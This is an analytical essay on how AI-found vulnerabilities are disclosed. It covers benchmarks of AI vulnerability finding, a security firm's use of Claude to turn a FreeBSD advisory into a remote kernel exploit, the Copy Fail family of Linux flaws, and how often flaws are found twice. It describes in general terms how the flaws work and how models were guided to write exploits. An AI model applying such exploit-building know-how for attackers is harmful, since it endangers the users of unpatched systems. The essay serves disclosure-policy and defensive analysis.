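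If scanning a whole kernel costs under $100, naming the component to search saves an attacker less than $100 in computing, but it can still save them most of the work of checking the results. At the rate of Fort's kernel scan, fifty files would yield perhaps one or two findings, or a few more if the component handles network data, where suspicious code is more common. An attacker could check all of them in an afternoon without relying on the scanner's ranking. Google Project Zero's view that a component's name reveals little therefore looks weakest when an attacker has a cheap scanner and few people to check its results.

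In July, AISLE's researchers published a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether ten inexpensive models could find 95 flaws that AISLE's systems had already found in eight open-source projects. For each flaw, the scanner received one to seven files, including the main vulnerable one, but no description of the flaw. A separate model judged whether a finding matched the original flaw in location, cause, conditions and effect.

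Over four passes, the best model found 65 of the 95. The result depended heavily on the programming language:

| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% |

Knowing the file was often enough to find the flaw in a web application written in JavaScript, but usually not in code written in C, the language of most operating systems and encryption libraries. Simecek and colleagues suggest that a flaw in C more often depends on what happens in parts of the program outside the file the model is reading. Flaws were also harder to find in longer source code, which agrees with Semgrep's comparison of files and functions.

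The models produced three to four separate findings for every flaw they rediscovered, far fewer than the hundreds Fort got from the kernel. Nobody checked whether the findings that didn't match were false or were other real flaws, so this ratio isn't a false-alarm rate. The researchers didn't run the same models without naming the target files, so the test doesn't show how much the file names helped. AISLE had found all 95 flaws with its own AI systems, so they may be easier than average for similar scanners to find.

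### Tests that vary the information

Semgrep compared two amounts of information on two flaws. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, compared four on a much larger collection of 1,507 past memory errors from 188 software projects. An AI agent had to write an input that crashed the old version of a program but not the corrected one. Each level added to what the agent had received at the level before:

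1. The program's source code.
2. A short description of the flaw.
3. A record of a crash caused by the flaw, with the names of the functions involved and the line numbers.
4. The patch and the corrected source code.

An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when given only the code, and 9.4% (141 flaws) when also given a description. Wang and colleagues report that the crash record and the patch each raised the success rate much further.

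The descriptions were short, with a median of 24 words, but they usually gave the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. This makes them more like a maintainer's advisory than an announcement that only names a product. The success rate nearly tripled when these details were given together, so the test can't show how much each one contributed.

The 3.5% figure also understates how many flaws an agent could find without help. If the agent crashed the program through a different flaw that the patch had not fixed, its attempt counted as a failure, though an attacker would accept either flaw. When the researchers later had agents search 431 projects for any flaw, the agents found real ones that nobody had reported.

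The benefit of a description is uncertain for flaws that were new to the model. Projects disclosed 142 of the flaws after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The agent reproduced 5 of these from the code alone and 8 with a description, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found no significant sign that models did better on older flaws because they remembered them, but there were too few successes among the 142 newer flaws to rule this out.

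GPT-4.1 is also far weaker than current models. The newest of these studies, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, November 2026), tested twelve versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, all small enough to run on one graphics card. It used ten CyberGym tasks and always gave the model a description. The models succeeded in 85% of runs on the six easier tasks and 19% on the four harder ones. Two of the easier tasks accept almost any input, even an empty file. In an earlier study by Fang and colleagues, which the paper cites, GPT-4 exploited most of the known flaws it was given, while the eight open models tested exploited none.

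In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failed ones, the model named the vulnerable function and understood what was wrong with it. The models had trouble writing a file that reached the faulty code. One task needed a valid image file of a rare type. In 13 of 36 runs the model never got the start of the file right, and all 13 failed. In one run, the model made 243 attempts with the same wrong first byte.

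A more exact location would have made little difference to these models, because they had already found where the flaw was. A sample file, or an error message showing why the program rejected their input, might have helped them more. An announcement that includes a working demonstration provides what they were missing, so it can help a weak imitator far more than the name of a function would.

### Which details help most?

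These tests allow only a partial ranking, because they used different models, flaws and definitions of success:

| Information | Measured benefit |
|---|---|
| Patch and corrected code, added to a description and a crash record | Large gain over a description alone (Wang and colleagues) |
| The function, instead of the whole file | Success in 24 of 40 runs instead of 2 for FreeBSD, and 3 instead of 0 for OpenBSD (Semgrep) |
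| A short description of the flaw, added to the code | 9.4% success instead of 3.5% (Wang and colleagues) |
| The type of flaw alone | Not measured separately |
| The component | Not measured separately |
| The product name | Not measured separately |

A patch probably helps most in finding a flaw, even though part of its measured gain came from the crash record. The median patch in CyberGym changed seven lines in one file, so a patch shows almost exactly where the flaw was, and the new lines usually show what was missing. Leaving the location out of an announcement therefore helps only until the patch is public.

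The order of the last three rows is a matter of judgement. Naming the component should help more than naming the product, because it removes far more code from the search. It helps least when the component is an obvious target, such as the part of an operating system that reads data from the network. The type of flaw might help a scanner choose what to look for, but if the software is written in C, a searcher will look for memory errors anyway. An unusual type, such as the OpenBSD flaw's faulty comparison, would help more, though most of Fort's models did not work out the flaw even when given that hint and the right function.

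A direct test would have the same model search for the same set of flaws several times, given first only the product name, then the component, then the file. It would count the flaws the model found and the false alarms somebody had to check. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a 920-task successor to CyberGym, could provide the flaws, because its tasks begin with finding the vulnerability without a description of it.

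## What followed when AI finds in FreeBSD and Linux were made public?

In the spring of 2026, the full details of two AI-found flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in Linux, were public. A security firm turned the FreeBSD flaw into a working exploit within three days. The Linux flaw was published with an exploit, and attacks and the discovery of several related flaws followed within two weeks.

### From advisory to exploit in three days

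In its advisory of 26 March, the FreeBSD Project told administrators that every supported version had the flaw, that an attacker might be able to run code in the kernel over the network, and that a kernel was safe if it had not loaded the faulty module. Attackers could learn all of this from the advisory too, along with the nature of the mistake.

On 29 March, the security firm Calif gave Claude a link to the advisory and asked it to set up a vulnerable test machine. According to the timeline in Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), work started at 9:45 a.m., and by 5 p.m. Claude had an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine. Claude worked for about four hours of that time, and Calif's operator was away from the keyboard for much of the day. Carlini and colleagues noted that the model was Opus 4.6.

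Calif published the exploit at the end of March, about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Rivals could therefore already know that a public model could exploit a serious FreeBSD flaw once it had the advisory. Anthropic's announcement added that a newer model had both found and exploited the flaw without human guidance.

Calif's operator gave Claude some guidance. The firm published all 44 prompts, typing errors included. In one, the operator told Claude to install whatever tools it needed and admitted to not knowing which. But the operator also kept rejecting half-finished results, such as an approach that needed earlier access to the machine and one that relied on changing the default settings. Another prompt told Claude to look at a different remote exploit in a neighbouring folder to see how that exploit handled the last stage.

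The target was also fairly easy. Calif points out that this version of FreeBSD lacks two defences that make the job harder on a modern Linux kernel. One reader commented under the post that AI had reached the exploit-writing standard of the 1990s. Another had tried the same thing with Claude's 4.6 models, which refused to write the exploit. Calif's experiment is therefore good evidence of what a security firm could do with an advisory and a public model, but weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

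Calif may also have known beforehand that the task was feasible. It mentions another exploit for the same flaw, also written by Claude, which someone had shared with the firm privately, but it doesn't say when.

Claude could do this with other advisories too. In *An AI audit of FreeBSD*, published in May, Calif released a few extra exploits. AI had written most of them from public FreeBSD advisories that came without a working demonstration. The advisories did not have to credit an AI or attract publicity for this to work.

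### Six AI finds in one month

Colin Percival, who leads FreeBSD's release engineering team, counted eight FreeBSD advisories in April and said that AI had found the flaws in six of them. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* (Fort, 2026) credits AISLE with three of the flaws, Carlini "using Claude" with two, and Calif and two individuals with one each. Percival's six most likely include Calif's flaw, although the credit in its advisory (FreeBSD, 2026) reads only "Ryan of Calif.io" and doesn't mention AI. Percival had asked researchers two weeks earlier to say when they used AI.

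Fort claims that AISLE and Anthropic are tied at three flaws each. He reaches Anthropic's total by adding the March flaw to Carlini's two. The count is a poor measure of the two AI systems because most of what Mythos Preview had found was still secret. Fort himself says AISLE has not matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

Six AI finds in one month might look like a reaction to the March advisory, or to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. The dates and the finders' own explanations offer little support for that:

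| Finder | Flaws in April's advisories | Earliest known date | Reason given for searching FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | Reported one of them on 18 March | None |
| Calif | 1 | Began an audit in March | To help volunteer maintainers |
| AISLE | 3 | FreeBSD fixed them on 29 April | None |

Anthropic reported one FreeBSD flaw eight days before the March advisory, according to its public record, *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026). The flaw appears to be one of the two that Carlini found, and the patch came out on 20 April. The maintainers therefore already had at least one of April's six finds when the first AI credit became public.

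*The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* dates Calif's audit to March. Calif began with a single prompt telling Opus 4.6 to check the code that handles data from the network. More than 25 AI agents reviewed at least 35 kernel files and produced 39 confirmed findings, three of which Calif developed into remote exploits. The other remote exploit in the neighbouring folder probably came from this audit. If so, the audit was under way by 29 March and may have started before the advisory.

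Calif said it worked with FreeBSD out of gratitude to the volunteers who maintain the software the internet runs on, and because it had noticed that the FreeBSD team was stretched thin. It had reported 15 kernel flaws by May. Calif mentions the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic found as the subject of its earlier exploit, but not as a reason for looking for others.

With AISLE's three flaws, it is hardest to tell whether Anthropic's announcement prompted the search. FreeBSD fixed them 22 days after the announcement. That would have been long enough to search, report the flaws and get a fix, since Calif says many of the flaws it reported were fixed in days. But AISLE could just as well have started months earlier, as it had with OpenSSL. Fort writes that FreeBSD matters because Anthropic chose it as a showcase. That explains why he compared the two companies' results, but not why his colleague Joshua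 Rogers had searched FreeBSD.

The only clear reaction to the March advisory is Calif's exploit. FOSS Force's *FreeBSD Launches AI-Assisted Project to Find and Fix Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in June that the FreeBSD Foundation, which supports the project, had organised its own six-month search using AI tools and paid security staff, funded by a $250,000 grant. By then outsiders had sent the project so many AI finds that the foundation hardly needed Anthropic's announcement to persuade it to search.

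### Copy Fail

Theori disclosed more about its Linux flaw, Copy Fail, than the FreeBSD Project's advisory had about the FreeBSD flaw. Its announcement on 29 April included a finished 732-byte exploit that let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. Xint had tried the same script on four versions of Linux and said that nearly every mainstream version built since 2017 was affected. It said it published the script so that defenders could test their systems and check that the patches worked.

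The mistake is in code that encrypts data. In 2017, a developer made this code faster by letting it write its results over its input. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, and all programs on the machine share those copies. The encryption code could sometimes write over part of a copy, so a user could change the kernel's version of a file that they were only allowed to read.

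A person and an AI system found the flaw together. According to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026), Theori credits its researcher Taeyang Lee with the initial idea about how the encryption code and the page cache might interact. Lee in effect gave the company's AI tool, Xint Code, a hint about where to look.

The security firm Antiy found Theori's announcement more useful than Anthropic's. In *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it called Anthropic's approach with Mythos Preview "somewhat veiled" and said security researchers could learn more from how Copy Fail came to light. It recommended Theori's combination of researchers and an AI platform as a model to study.

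### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Other researchers soon found the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the kernel. In Rice (2026), in *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck counts five flaws in the family. In each of them, the kernel changes data in place without checking whether the memory belongs to a shared copy of a file. These are the main ones:

| | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag | Fragnesia |
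|---|---|---|---|
| Became public | 29 April | 7 May | 13 May |
| Finder | Theori | Hyunwoo Kim | William Bowling, of the V12 team |
| Part of the kernel | Cryptography | Two network protocols, IPsec and RxRPC | IPsec |
| Exploitable since | 2017 | January 2017 (IPsec) and June 2023 (RxRPC) | 5 May 2026, by Kim's analysis |
| Use of AI | Yes, with a researcher's initial idea | Unconfirmed | Probable |

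Dirty Frag is two flaws that Kim combined because each works on Linux versions where the other doesn't. He reported both to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), so he needed about a day if he started when Copy Fail was announced. He had agreed to keep them secret until 12 May, but published on 7 May after someone else released an exploit for one of them. The proposed fix for that flaw was already public.

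Of the people who built on these finds, Kim is the clearest about his motive. He writes in *Dirty Frag* that Copy Fail "was the motivation for starting this research". He explains that his IPsec flaw ends in the same faulty operation as Copy Fail but reaches it by another route. Administrators who had followed Theori's advice to switch off the faulty encryption module were therefore still exposed.

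Kim was well prepared to act on the news. On his personal page, he lists a 2025 Pwnie Award for best privilege escalation (an attack that gives an ordinary account full control of a system) and three prizes from Google's contest for Linux kernel exploits. He was like a team in the worked example with a high chance of success per attempt. He already knew that Linux had flaws of this sort, and he learned from Copy Fail what kind of mistake to look for.

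Nobody has confirmed that Kim used AI to find Dirty Frag. Rice says that AI helped uncover both Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, but offers no evidence that it was used for Dirty Frag, and Kim doesn't mention AI on his page about it. Rice also describes a pattern in which an AI-assisted find attracts attention and other researchers then "train their own AI models on the original find". If Kim didn't use AI, then Dirty Frag, the best-documented follow-up, doesn't fit that pattern.

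Fragnesia fits it better, since Rice describes V12 as a group that uses AI agents to search for flaws. In *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, James (2026) forwarded V12's announcement to a mailing list for security professionals and noted that the flaw resembled Dirty Frag more than Copy Fail.

Solar Designer (2026), replying in the same thread, posted an analysis by Kim which found that the patch for Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw had accidentally made Fragnesia possible. By Kim's account, attackers could have exploited Fragnesia for only about nine days, starting on 5 May. V12 had claimed that Fragnesia affected every version with Dirty Frag, and Schaumann (2026) asked in the thread which account was right. Rice's explanation supports Kim on the main point, which is that the patch made an old mistake exploitable.

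If that is correct, nobody could have exploited Fragnesia when Theori announced Copy Fail. The announcement set off a chain of finds, and a hurried repair then created another vulnerability. V12's first proposed patch for Fragnesia missed other ways to reach the same bug, and researchers published another variant on 15 May. V12 also published PinTheft, a related flaw in a network module that, among the common versions of Linux, only Arch Linux includes by default.

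Schaumann objected to how V12 released Fragnesia. As he understood it, the team had put the exploit code online without warning the kernel's developers or the companies that distribute Linux. He suspected that the team wanted to use the attention around the earlier flaw to promote an AI service. The publicity around Copy Fail may therefore have encouraged others both to look for flaws and to publish them quickly.

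### Did people respond to the news or to the details?

Several facts about Linux became public on different dates in April, which makes it possible to compare their effects:

- On 1 April, the fix for Copy Fail entered the kernel's public source code, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026).
- On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in Linux. InfoQ had also reported that month on five Linux kernel flaws that Carlini had found with Claude Code and a very simple script.
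- On 22 April, Copy Fail received its CVE number.
- On 29 April, Theori published the explanation, the prompt and the exploit.

By early April, people who followed the subject knew that AI could find serious flaws in the Linux kernel, but there is no public sign that this knowledge led anyone to Dirty Frag. The public fix for Copy Fail also had no visible effect for four weeks. Then Kim reported the two flaws he had found within about a day of Theori's announcement, and another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported the same problem on 30 April.

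Coincidence is a poor explanation for the timing. If somebody was certain to report Kim's IPsec flaw in 2026, and every day was equally likely, the chance of the report falling on 29 or 30 April would be about 1 in 180. Kim's statement makes coincidence even less plausible.

The full details therefore had an effect that the bare news didn't. But the fix also contained much of the important detail, and it apparently went unnoticed for a month. Readers learned from Theori's announcement which of the kernel's many code changes was worth studying. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Shepherd, 2026) quotes a participant in a mailing-list discussion who complained that nobody could have seen why this flaw was "special" until Theori released its exploit code. In Bostrom's terms, the announcement created an attention hazard on top of the data hazard.

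This weakens the idea that a public patch amounts to disclosure, at least for a project as busy as the Linux kernel. Most researchers evidently wait for the announcement, but an attacker who checks every change may find the important ones, and would have had a four-week head start here. FreeBSD, however, published its patch with an advisory explaining its purpose, so Calif did not have to work out which change mattered.

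Calif, Kim and V12 all worked from full details, and at least Calif also used a model that anyone could rent, so their work can't be used to estimate what would have happened if Theori had announced only that its AI had found a serious flaw in Linux. Kim might have searched anyway, but he would have had the whole kernel to search and no example to compare with the code he was reading.

### Would a flaw found by a person have had the same effect?

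If Lee had found Copy Fail without Xint Code and published the same exploit, Kim would probably still have looked for related flaws. The reasons he gives are technical, namely that the flaws belong to the same family and share a faulty operation. Security researchers and attackers were searching for variants of published flaws long before they had AI.

The disclosure of Dirty Pipe, a well-known Linux flaw from the same family, seems not to have prompted a similar search. It became public in 2022, before language models could do this kind of work. Copy Fail and Kim's IPsec flaw, both in the kernel since 2017, stayed there for another four years, and a developer introduced the RxRPC flaw in June 2023, more than a year after Dirty Pipe became public. If finds by people drew the same search as finds by AI, someone should perhaps have found the two older flaws in 2022.

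But Dirty Pipe was less closely related. It concerned how the kernel moves data between programs, whereas Copy Fail showed that encryption code could cause the same damage, and IPsec also encrypts data. InfoQ suggests the flaws also lasted so long because people who review encryption code mostly check whether the encryption is secure, and seldom ask whose memory the results end up in. The explanation of Copy Fail showed reviewers that they should check this, and it would have done so even if a person had found the flaw.

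AI's involvement mattered more to people who had less skill than Kim or had a product to sell. Xint Code's hour-long scan suggested that more flaws could be found with little effort, and The Record's *Dirty Frag* notes that the scan's other finds were in the same area of the kernel and still private when Kim published. A reader with a capable model therefore had good reason to scan that code too.

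The AI credit may have helped attract Calif to this flaw. The firm presented its result as the first remote kernel exploit in which AI had both found the flaw and written the attack, a claim it could not have made about a flaw found by a person. But Calif also had AI write exploits from other advisories, so it might have done the same with this one anyway. The credit probably affected which flaw Calif chose and how it described the result more than whether it tried to turn advisories into exploits.

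AI also mattered earlier. Without Xint Code, Theori might not have found Copy Fail in March 2026, and Kim would then have had nothing to follow up that April. This effect came from the tool itself and would have been the same if Theori had not said how it found the flaw.

### Attacks on Copy Fail

CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added Copy Fail on 1 May, two days after Theori's announcement, and cited evidence of active exploitation, according to The Hacker News (2026). A copy of the catalogue entry at GCVE (2026) gives the same date and a deadline of 15 May for dealing with the flaw. The entry lists use in ransomware attacks as "Unknown".

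The listing shows that someone had attacked a real system by 1 May, but not who, how often, or when the attacks began. CyberScoop reported a few days later that researchers did not yet know how many organisations had been affected. A researcher at the security firm Rapid7 told the site that attackers would first need some other way into a machine, which he called "a large limiting factor". The flaw is most dangerous on shared computers, such as cloud servers that run customers' programs.

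A published script that works on almost every Linux machine is a much simpler explanation for attacks that came to light within two days than attackers working from the fix of 1 April. Attackers who obtained the script did not need their own model or any understanding of the flaw. Some attackers could still have used the fix to exploit the flaw before Theori announced it. Such attacks would have been hard to notice, because the exploit changes only the copy of a file in memory, not the file on disk.

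Sources disagree about whether the major Linux distributions had issued patches by the day of the announcement. CyberScoop says they had, while InfoQ says they began to do so in the following days. If InfoQ is right, Theori's exploit was available before many users had a patch. Those users could still protect themselves by switching off the faulty module, which Xint said would cause no noticeable trouble on the vast majority of systems.

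Attackers and researchers did less independent work on Copy Fail than the hundreds of exploits in circulation suggest. Fewer than 15% of those that Rice and his colleagues at VulnCheck reviewed contained a real improvement, such as support for an older version of the programming language. Some of these improvements would help an attacker whose target couldn't run the original script, but the copies mostly wasted the time of defenders who had to read them.

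Rice also writes that the time between a public change to the kernel's code and a working exploit on GitHub has shrunk from weeks to hours, but he gives no figures. Copy Fail is a counterexample, because four weeks passed between the public fix and the first published exploit, which came from the flaw's finder.

The related flaws were potentially a greater danger than the copies. When Theori published its explanation, Copy Fail had a fix but Dirty Frag did not. If Kim could find Dirty Frag in about a day, an equally skilled attacker could have done the same and kept it secret. For about a week, that attacker could have taken over machines even if their administrators had installed the Copy Fail patch promptly. There is no evidence that anyone did this. Waiting for a patch before publishing full details protects users against the flaw itself, but they may remain exposed to closely related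 flaws unless someone has already looked for those too.

### Do attackers act on the news alone?

No published account of the FreeBSD flaw, Copy Fail or its relatives shows an attacker acting merely on the news that an AI had found a flaw. The attacks using Copy Fail came after the release of a complete exploit, which was all most attackers needed. The people known to have searched for more flaws afterwards were security researchers who reported or published what they found.

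As with DARPA's released systems, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence, because attackers keep their work secret, while researchers gain credit by explaining theirs. If the news about Mythos Preview had led a criminal group to start scanning Linux in April, outsiders would have learned of it only when somebody caught the group using a new flaw, and even then they would not have known why the search began. CISA's catalogue records which flaws attackers use, but not what led attackers to look for them.

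The companies that run AI models may have better evidence. They can see what customers ask for, so they could check whether more people asked a model to search kernel code in the weeks after 7 April than before, and whether the increase came from new accounts or known security firms. A rise after 29 April that focused on encryption code would instead suggest that people were responding to the details of Copy Fail. This comparison would miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Evidence about them would have to come from private messages or seized computers, as it did with Zawahiri's note about anthrax.

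## Would rivals and attackers have found out anyway?

The strongest reply to worries about announcements is that rivals and attackers could make the same discoveries later without help. The people who built on Copy Fail within days, for example, might have found its relatives on their own. Rivals and attackers can rent similar models, read the same papers and search the same code, so an announcement only lets them learn things sooner. If another group would have found a flaw in two weeks, revealing it today gives attackers only two extra weeks.

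The reply is right that the harm depends on how much time the announcement saves rivals and attackers. That depends on whether the announcement concerns a capability or a particular flaw. Even if every large laboratory knows that AI can find flaws in operating systems, it could still take years for anyone else to find a given one. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, was in the code for 27 years.

It also matters who else would have found the flaw. A second finder may be a single firm that reports it quietly, whereas a published explanation is available to every attacker at once. Most of the people who circulated copies of Theori's exploit would probably never have found Copy Fail themselves.

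### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Governments that keep flaws secret for spying need to know how soon somebody else will find them, and two studies from 2017 tried to measure this. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published by the American research organisation RAND, examined 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and made public about 5.7% of the flaws behind the exploits in the group's stock. Over all 14 years, the figure was about 40%.

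In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two different parties had reported the same serious flaw to the developers of Chrome, Firefox, Android or OpenSSL. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had a second finder. The higher range that people often quote, 15 to 20%, comes from the paper's first version, which Schneier (2017) summarised in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. The researchers lowered their estimate after discovering that some of Chrome's "duplicates" were automatic entries or repeat reports from one person.

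RAND mostly studied flaws that a skilled team had turned into exploits and kept to itself. The other study covered flaws found by people who wanted to report them, often to the same few companies. Neither study could count criminals or spies who found a flaw and told nobody.

### The odds of keeping a secret for 90 days

Many finders withhold details for about 90 days. If *a* is the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within a year, the chance within 90 days is

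1 − (1 − *a*)^(90/365)

The formula assumes a constant rate, so a flaw that has stayed secret for 80 days is as likely to come out the next day as it was on the first day.

| Estimate | Within a year | Within 90 days, by the formula | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.87% in 90 days |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.2% | 2.6% | 6.9% in the first month |
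| Herr and colleagues, first version, upper figure | 20% | 5.4% | None for all programs together |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 13.9% in the first month |

For Chrome and Android, the constant rate is clearly wrong. More than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first, and by the first version's figures, rediscovery in Android had reached 20% after 90 days. One likely reason is that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so people find the easy ones again quickly and the hard ones remain. People also have little reason to report a flaw once there is a patch, so later rediscoveries go unrecorded.

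A constant rate fits RAND's data better, but two of the study's results are hard to reconcile. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average. At a constant rate, outsiders would then expose about 13.5% of exploits a year, more than twice the headline figure. The headline figure is a median, so a few years with high rates hardly affect it, and it seems to include flaws whose status nobody knew. The higher rate would raise the 90-day figure from 1.4% to 3.5%.

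These older figures weaken the argument that others would have found out anyway. Even at Android's 20%, four flaws in five would stay secret for 90 days, and revealing one of those early would tell attackers about a flaw they would not otherwise have known. But a finder with a large batch should expect others to find some of the same flaws. Out of 1,000, others would find between 14 and 59 within 90 days by the formula, and 200 at Android's measured rate.

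### Linux maintainers stop treating AI finds as secret

All of this data predates AI agents. Ablon and Bogart foresaw that the rediscovery rate could rise if many researchers used the same techniques, because they might then often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. People who all search with the same few models are in a similar position.

Linux's maintainers noticed the effect early in 2026. The longtime kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote on 31 March, in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), that the private security list used to get two or three reports a week and was now getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said that every day there were also cases of different people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. A month later, Clemens Lang of Red Hat told an Openwall mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting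 the same flaws while the flaws were still under embargo.

Linux creator Linus Torvalds announced a policy change on 17 May, writing that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". An earlier version applied this rule only to bugs that were already public or trivial to discover, for example with a widely available scanner.

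The maintainers assume that others already know a bug's location, but they still try to protect the full detail. They tell reporters not to publish the input that triggers the bug and to offer it to maintainers privately instead.

Their policy is also partly about workload. Torvalds complained that a private list makes duplication worse, because reporters can't see what others have sent. Most bugs reported to the security team also turn out to be ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. The maintainers have seen many duplicates, but they didn't publish how often serious flaws were found more than once.

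The closest thing to a collision rate from 2026 comes from Samba, a file-sharing program. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Samba developer Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs are reported to the project more than once. He gave no time period. If the second reports all arrived within 90 days, the rate would be more than five times the rate the formula gives for any older estimate, but less than twice what Android's developers saw a decade earlier. AI may therefore have made duplicate reports as common in many projects as they once were only in the most popular targets.

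In the same discussion, though, a contributor who signs as ROI AI (2026) reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that one major project had not called any of their dozen or so finds a duplicate. If a third of such reports had a second finder, the chance that none of 12 did would be less than 1%. At the older rate of 12.7%, it would be about 20%. But the project may not have told the reporter about duplicates, and a dozen reports to one project are too few to establish how common duplicates are.

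### Easy finds recur more than hard ones

Most duplicate reports that maintainers receive are of easy flaws, because many people find them. Suppose a program has 30 easy flaws and 70 hard ones, and any team using AI has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. One team finds about 27 easy flaws and one or two hard ones. A second team will find about 86% of the flaws the first team found. But each hard flaw on the first team's list had only a 2% chance of appearing on the second's, so a maintainer who sees both lists could wrongly conclude from the overlap that AI finds are never secret.

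Real tests show a similar split. *PROBE* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on a set of known bugs and checked which ones another model found. The other model found 87% of the bugs that Luna had found in all nine runs, but only 5% of those Luna had always missed. If the models had found bugs at random within each category, the other model would have found 12 to 17% of the bugs, however often Luna had found them.

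The same researchers found that AI agents' discoveries overlap much more with other agents' than with people's. For a typical type of bug, one run of Luna was about six times as likely to find a bug that another run had found as one that people had found. Someone else using AI is therefore much more likely than an attacker working by hand to find a bug that an AI has already found.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared eight agents. Seven of them succeeded at least 90% of the time on flaws that nearly all the others found. On flaws that only a few others found, the best four succeeded about half the time and the rest at most 20% of the time. There were 23 flaws that no agent found, far more than would be expected if the agents missed flaws independently, so they seem to share blind spots.

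Shared blind spots matter because many searchers could otherwise make up for each one's low odds. In the example above, if 100 teams search independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one finds a given hard flaw. If they all use models that overlook the same things, the chance is much lower.

Whether a model finds a flaw also depends partly on luck. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, a single pass found on average only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. Ten inexpensive models, with four passes each, together found 84 of the 95 flaws, but every model was told which files to read.

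The most relevant hard cases are the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six of these flaws, giving them the file that contained each one. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Vidoc did better on some of the flaws Anthropic announced by assigning a separate agent to each section of a file, so the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Even so, a rival with a good public model and the right file could easily have missed most of the six.

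A flaw that is hard to find now may soon become easier to find. In the comparison of eight agents, the newer GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. A rate measured with one generation of models therefore becomes outdated when the next one comes out. A finder who expects a hard-to-find flaw to stay secret for 90 days is assuming that nobody will search the same code with a better model in that time.

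### A flaw that attackers already knew

In July 2025, Google described a flaw that attackers had found first. Walker wrote that the SQLite flaw Big Sleep found that summer, CVE-2025-6965, had been "known only to threat actors". Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence group, wrote in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* that her group's intelligence had led to the search. She added that without the agent, a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code to locate the flaw.

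The flaw is real and has a public catalogue number. But neither account names the attackers, describes the intelligence or includes an exploit, so outsiders can't check whether anyone was about to use the flaw. The claim that only attackers knew of it is even harder to support, because Google could not know who else had found it and kept quiet.

If Google's account is accurate, keeping the flaw secret would not have protected anyone from those attackers. But the case doesn't show how often AI and attackers independently find the same flaw, because the attackers' activity led Google to this one. Herr and colleagues mention a similar case, a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Somebody else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in it. They caution that the leak isn't enough to calculate a reliable rate.

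CyberScoop reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-found flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. One might expect a higher rate if attackers routinely found the same flaws as researchers using AI. This is weak evidence against widespread overlap, because the count covers only detected attacks. It also doesn't separate attackers who found a flaw themselves from those who read about it, as most attackers who used Copy Fail did.

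### What a well-informed rival already knows

The argument that others would have found out anyway is much stronger for the general capability. A week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Tarreau described the flood of mostly correct reports, and Willison (2026) reposted his comment on 3 April. Anyone who followed Linux security already knew that outsiders were finding real kernel bugs with AI every day.

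Methods are public too. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent workflow and its use on Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, the core of Apple's operating systems, device firmware and web applications. A rival can learn from it that one general procedure works on very different kinds of software. Published tests also show which models to use. In the comparison of eight agents, the open-weight GLM 5.3 was among the top four, which did not differ significantly from one another.

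Papers and benchmarks reveal much less about unreleased models. Rivals could not test Mythos Preview before April 2026, so they had to learn from the announcement how much better it was at writing exploits.

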